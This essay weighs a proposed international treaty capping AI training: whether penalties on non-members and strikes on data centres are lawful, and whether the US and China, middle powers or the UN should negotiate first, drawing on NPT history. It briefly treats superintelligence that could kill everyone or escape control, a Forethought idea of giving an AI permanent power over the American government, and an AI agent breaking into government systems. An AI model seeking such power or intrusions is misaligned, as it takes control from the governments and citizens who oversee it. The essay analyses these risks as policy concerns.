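Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. Most of the draft's penalties are consistent with this rule, because a government can usually decide what to sell. France, Russia, Israel and Kenya all belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules limit discrimination between members but make exceptions for essential security interests.

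The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Under the draft, members promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but a state that never joined could still call them that. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, which the UN Charter recognises "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think a state may also act just before an attack, when the need is, in an American phrase from the 1840s, "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run fits neither description well, since it is not an attack and its owner may mean no harm. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger would be so large and sudden that states may have to act first, since they might have no chance to defend themselves once a superintelligence capable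 of killing everyone was finished.

That argument is strong if the danger is certain, but governments would usually be acting on a disputed estimate. It also doesn't depend on the treaty, so if it is sound, Russia could use it today to justify attacking an American data centre that was training above the draft's ceiling. The Security Council's condemnation of Israel after the Osirak strike suggests that most governments would reject the argument.

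The Security Council has better legal authority, because every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists, although Pakistan and others objected that 15 governments should not legislate for the rest. The Council could impose a training ceiling in the same way. It could bind Israel and Kenya without their agreement, but Russia or France could veto the resolution.

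The moral objection is that powerful countries would impose rules on people who had no part in making them. One reply is that a government that allows the training of a dangerous system also imposes a risk of being killed on people who never agreed to it. This is a good defence of stopping the training itself, even in a state that has not joined.

This argument is a poor defence of the wider penalties. A Kenyan hospital that runs an existing model on a few dozen chips endangers nobody abroad, yet the draft would deny it those chips because its government had not signed. Members would have a much better answer to the objection if they sold ordinary chips to outsiders without restrictions and AI chips to any outsider who accepted inspection.

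## Whether to start with two states or with many

The United States and China could agree first and then invite other states, middle powers could form a coalition and press them both, or every state could negotiate at the United Nations from the start. An agreement needs fewer penalties for outsiders if most states helped to write it. But with more states negotiating, there are more demands to reconcile, and the United States and China, which matter most, may stay away.

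### Washington and Beijing first

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead to MIRI's draft agreement, though they call the path hypothetical and do not recommend it. In the first stage, the US and Chinese presidents would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In the second, their officials would set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs. Once a year they would exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them. Other countries could begin to disclose similar information voluntarily, in the same format.

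In the third stage, the two governments would negotiate the training ceiling and test ways to check each other's chips, while more countries made safety commitments and helped pay for shared research facilities. The formal agreement would follow in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

By late November 2026 the two governments had made a small start on the first two stages, with their planned incident channel and the reported understanding on military AI. They had made no known promise about cyberattacks and had not exchanged lists of data centres. In Shenzhen they pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Kyle Chan of Brookings had expected little more, calling an AI arms control treaty "very,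 very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in the same newspaper's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

MIRI argues that rivals can still cooperate against a common danger, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Germany had already bombed Britain and invaded the Soviet Union when they became allies, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence and Trump thinks AI is mostly good. MIRI concedes that the threat may not seem clear or external today, but expects it to become clearer.

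The main weakness of starting with two states is that nothing much happens until both governments are frightened, and they may not be frightened at the same time. Other states can do little to hurry them and might see the terms only after the two have settled them.

### A coalition of middle powers first

The most detailed plan for a coalition assumes that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence. Each would have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respected its independence. Even a loyal superpower could not protect its allies if it lost control of its AI. The plan therefore calls for middle powers to band together and stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

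The coalition's agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The proposal is based on the view that a coalition of that size could put real pressure on a superpower and could form without one. Until the agreement took effect, signatories would not have to impose penalties that might provoke retaliation.

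The population requirement is much harder to meet than the output requirement. The European Union and India together would narrowly meet both, with about 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of population. Without India, a coalition of the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Brazil would have over 30 per cent of output but only about 12 per cent of population. It would need to add several populous countries, such as Indonesia and Nigeria. India could therefore ask for a lot in return for joining, and it has just signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration. The rule also gives Kenya some weight, since it has more people than Canada.

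Members of the coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to use force in self-defence. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the coalition. The hope is that as the coalition grew, one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to join too.

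The obvious objection is that Washington could threaten or reward coalition members one at a time until enough of them left. Canada's experience suggests this can work quickly. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Gideon Rachman warns in his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

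The plan acknowledges that its first version does not deal with the problem. It suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect, but relies mainly on members' beliefs. It argues that a government would be hard to tempt to defect if it believed that even the best outcome of the race was permanent American domination.

This reply is only partly convincing. Heavy penalties for leaving would discourage states from joining. The conviction would also have to survive elections in many countries at once, and it was not widespread in 2026, when even the leaders who called for control of frontier AI did not ask for a slowdown. The paper also acknowledges that a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept complete isolation to reach it first.

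The coalition's best leverage would come from its chip suppliers, not its share of world output. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could withhold equipment, materials and memory that American companies would need years to replace. But the Dutch company ASML also depends on the United States, because it builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Each side could stop the other's production, so the outcome would depend on which could bear the losses longer.

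A milder version would rely on access to customers instead of embargoes. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr to make companies pass safety tests and independent audits before selling AI in the combined markets of countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. This would give companies a reason to test their models, but a developer could still train a dangerous one and use it in its home country.

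Middle powers have tried before to jointly pressure the superpowers. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Slovenia formed a coalition for nuclear disarmament in 1998, according to NTI's *New Agenda Coalition*, though Sweden and Slovenia later left. Two years later, the five nuclear powers in the NPT accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They set no date, and when they failed to act, the coalition had nothing it could withhold from them.

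### Bargaining for access instead

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, thinks middle powers should try to share in superintelligence. It has in mind Britain, other European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which the United States needs in order to stay ahead of China. These countries could host secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI, invest in those companies, and use their models so widely that cutting off access would be expensive.

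If Washington refused them access anyway, they would need a credible threat to sell their chips and equipment to China instead. Later they might demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. Finally, they would ask for superintelligence that will not attack them or take away their sovereignty, whatever its owners want. Forethought admits that this might mean giving an AI permanent power over the American government, and that outsiders would find it very hard to verify.

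The plan suits the Netherlands or Taiwan better than Kenya, which has little to withhold. For the suppliers, the choice depends mostly on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If someone could, access to it would be very valuable, and a halt would sacrifice large benefits. If MIRI is right that nobody could, access would be worthless, and sending more chips to American developers would bring the danger sooner. Forethought suggests demanding a pause if the United States were heading for total dominance, but only as a stopgap.

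Middle powers don't have to choose yet, because they need independent testing and early warnings under either strategy. They would have to choose once the United States asked them to supply chips for training runs they wanted to ban.

### Every state from the start

Many governments say they want the UN or another global body to take the lead. Britain did not sign the September appeal, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised the General Assembly that month that Britain would lead on a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain will also chair the G20 in 2027.

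A majority of the UN General Assembly could vote to open negotiations. Every member could then send a delegation, and the conference would adopt a text by consensus or by vote before governments ratified it. Kenya would have the same formal say as the United States, and nobody could fairly call the result a private deal between two powers.

Talks among many states can move quickly. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention in December 1990, and governments agreed on the text in May 1992. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, largely because the United States opposed them.

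When many states insist on a strict treaty, the powers it targets can stay away. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons after talks that every nuclear-armed state boycotted. The treaty has been in force since 2021 and has not led to the removal of any warheads. A UN conference on AI would face the same problem. The United States could block a limit on AI training if the conference required consensus, or refuse to take part if it decided by majority vote.

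### The committee with an empty French chair

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which negotiated most of the NPT, combined a deal between two powers with talks among many. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create it in 1961. According to a declassified U.S. State Department history, it had five members from NATO, five from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and eight that were non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

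France had a seat on the committee but never took it. De Gaulle considered the committee a propaganda exercise and wanted direct negotiations instead, but other governments did not accept this. The communist government in Beijing, which was not yet in the UN, had no seat.

The American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairs, and the committee worked by consensus. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999) recalls in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that in practice the two agreed on texts and then presented them to the others. They did much of the hardest work outside the committee, in private meetings in New York from late September 1966 until almost Christmas. There they nearly finished the treaty's first two articles, which ban handing over and acquiring nuclear weapons.

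The eight non-aligned members had tried to set the terms earlier. In a joint memorandum they listed five principles for a treaty, and the General Assembly endorsed such principles in November 1965. One was that nuclear and non-nuclear states should have balanced obligations. *NPT@50*, published by the Indian research institute IDSA, notes that this did not stop the superpowers from drafting the treaty they wanted.

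The eight also failed to act as a bloc. The *Note on Meeting of the Non-Aligned Group at the Eighteen Nation Committee* (1967) records an argument between their deputies that March, in which they agreed on nothing. Tello of Mexico wanted a common position quickly, because he thought nobody would be able to change a joint American and Soviet draft. Osman of the United Arab Republic refused, saying the eight were only an informal gathering and that his government wanted to stay flexible.

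Tello was too pessimistic. Individual members won several changes, which another part of the history by the U.S. Department of State describes.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Articles on peaceful nuclear energy, peaceful nuclear explosions, disarmament and regional nuclear-free zones | Became Articles IV to VII, after the co-chairs rewrote them |
| Sweden | Firmer wording on disarmament, a reminder of the promise to seek a full test ban, and the option of a review every five years | In the treaty, with small changes |
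| Brazil | A right for every state to develop peaceful nuclear explosives, and a development fund paid for by disarmament | Not in the treaty |
| Nigeria | Majority votes at review conferences | Not in the treaty |
| India | Limits on the nuclear powers' own arsenals to match everyone else's duties | Only the promise to negotiate |

When the co-chairs took their draft to the General Assembly in spring 1968, they accepted further amendments to satisfy non-nuclear states, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009). These included a promise to consider the needs of developing areas when sharing nuclear technology.

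The superpowers gave up little by accepting most of these changes. *Editor notes selected key documents from UK state papers*, which introduces a collection of British documents, points out that the negotiators gave relatively little attention to peaceful uses and disarmament. They worried much more about inspections and NATO's nuclear arrangements, where the eight had less influence. The articles were still useful to non-nuclear states, which have cited the disarmament promise against the nuclear powers at review conferences ever since.

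Pressure from outside the committee may also have helped. Non-nuclear states had planned their own conference for August 1968. American officials thought this was one reason Moscow agreed to present a full draft that January, although they were guessing at Soviet motives.

### Why India refused

India took part in the talks throughout but would not sign the treaty. It objected that five countries could keep their nuclear weapons while everyone else gave up the option of having them. The committee also could not solve India's security problem with China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first nuclear weapon two years later. China had no part in the talks and denounced the draft treaty as American and Soviet collusion.

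When the General Assembly voted on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968, India, Brazil and Burma abstained, as did France, according to the IAEA's record. The other five of the eight non-aligned states on the negotiating committee voted for it. Burma joined the treaty in 1992 and Brazil in 1998, but India never did. Taking part in the negotiations gave the eight a chance to improve the treaty, but it could not make up for the absence of China, the country India feared most.

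The committee's treaty still did fairly well. American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to seek nuclear weapons. Only five more countries have built them since the treaty opened for signature, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), which adds that how much the treaty contributed to this is debatable. Ratification also came in steps, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020). Efforts focused first on American allies, especially West Germany and Japan. Both had joined by 1977, and efforts then turned to non-aligned states.

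### Three deals among a few powers

The United States, Britain and Japan settled the main terms of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty before presenting them to France and Italy. The treaty capped France's battleships at 175,000 tons, a third of the American or British total and the same as Italy's. France had wanted twice as much and resented being equal to Italy. Prime Minister Aristide Briand accepted the cap only if the treaty did not limit the number of smaller ships, such as cruisers and submarines. Navies then competed to build cruisers, and in 1930 France refused to accept new limits on them. Japan, which disliked its own limit relative to the American and British ones, gave notice in 1934 that it would end the treaty, which expired two years later.

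In an AI agreement, France might likewise accept a training ceiling on condition that the agreement did not restrict algorithm research. That would be bad for the other members, since better algorithms would steadily make the ceiling less effective.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 in Moscow in under two weeks, after a larger committee in Geneva had failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban. More than a hundred other states signed within months. France and China rejected the treaty and carried out about 60 more tests in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worth having because most of the fallout had come from the countries that signed, but a limit on AI training might fail if two states rejected it and kept training.

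The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in under four years. China remained free to build such missiles, but this hardly mattered at first because it had few. In 2017 an American admiral told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

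The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Its official reason was that Russia had broken the treaty, but China's missiles made leaving more attractive. Scher and colleagues note that Russia dropped its remaining restraint in 2025. A deal between Washington and Beijing could weaken in the same way if South Korea or France kept building frontier AI outside it, and much faster if algorithms kept improving.

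### An order for each agreement

An incident hotline should start with the United States and China, because only they need to answer it. In mid-November they still relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA. Inviting more governments would not settle what counts as an incident or who answers the call, the two questions an investor raises in The Straits Times.

Other countries can set up their own hotlines without joining an existing one. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, France arranged its own with Moscow in 1966, and Britain did the same in 1967. Australia could ask the United States for something similar, so that it would hear promptly if an American AI agent broke into another Australian government system.

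Middle powers should go first on testing standards. No single country has to join for the tests to be useful, and companies that want to sell in Europe, Japan or India have a commercial reason to pass them. The EU already has a law to build on. In October Britain was considering compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents, Chatham House notes, and in November several large American developers accepted some independent testing by signing the Paris Call.

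Trump might treat joint standards as the "globalist regulation" he opposes and threaten tariffs against one member at a time. The members would be harder to divide if they agreed on one set of tests that a company could take once to sell in all their markets. Washington might find that easier to tolerate than a dozen national systems. Bessent has said that the United States and China expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The middle powers could offer both countries shared tests without asking either to sign anything. The UN could help later by bringing in countries and languages that the first tests left out.

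A limit on training has to begin with the United States and China, but in late 2026 neither had proposed one, and Trump still opposed any such limit. A coalition of middle powers probably could not force them to agree. It could still prepare by tracking chip shipments and testing inspection methods. It could also agree on a few demands before a joint American and Chinese draft appeared, as Tello wanted the eight to do in 1967.

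If the two powers then decided to negotiate, they should settle the ceiling and their mutual inspections between themselves, but show the text to others before finalizing it. Chip suppliers and other countries with frontier developers should see it first, since they could undermine the ceiling soonest. A larger committee could then propose changes, as Mexico and Sweden did, but not block the ceiling. Finally, the General Assembly should endorse the agreement and invite every state to join.
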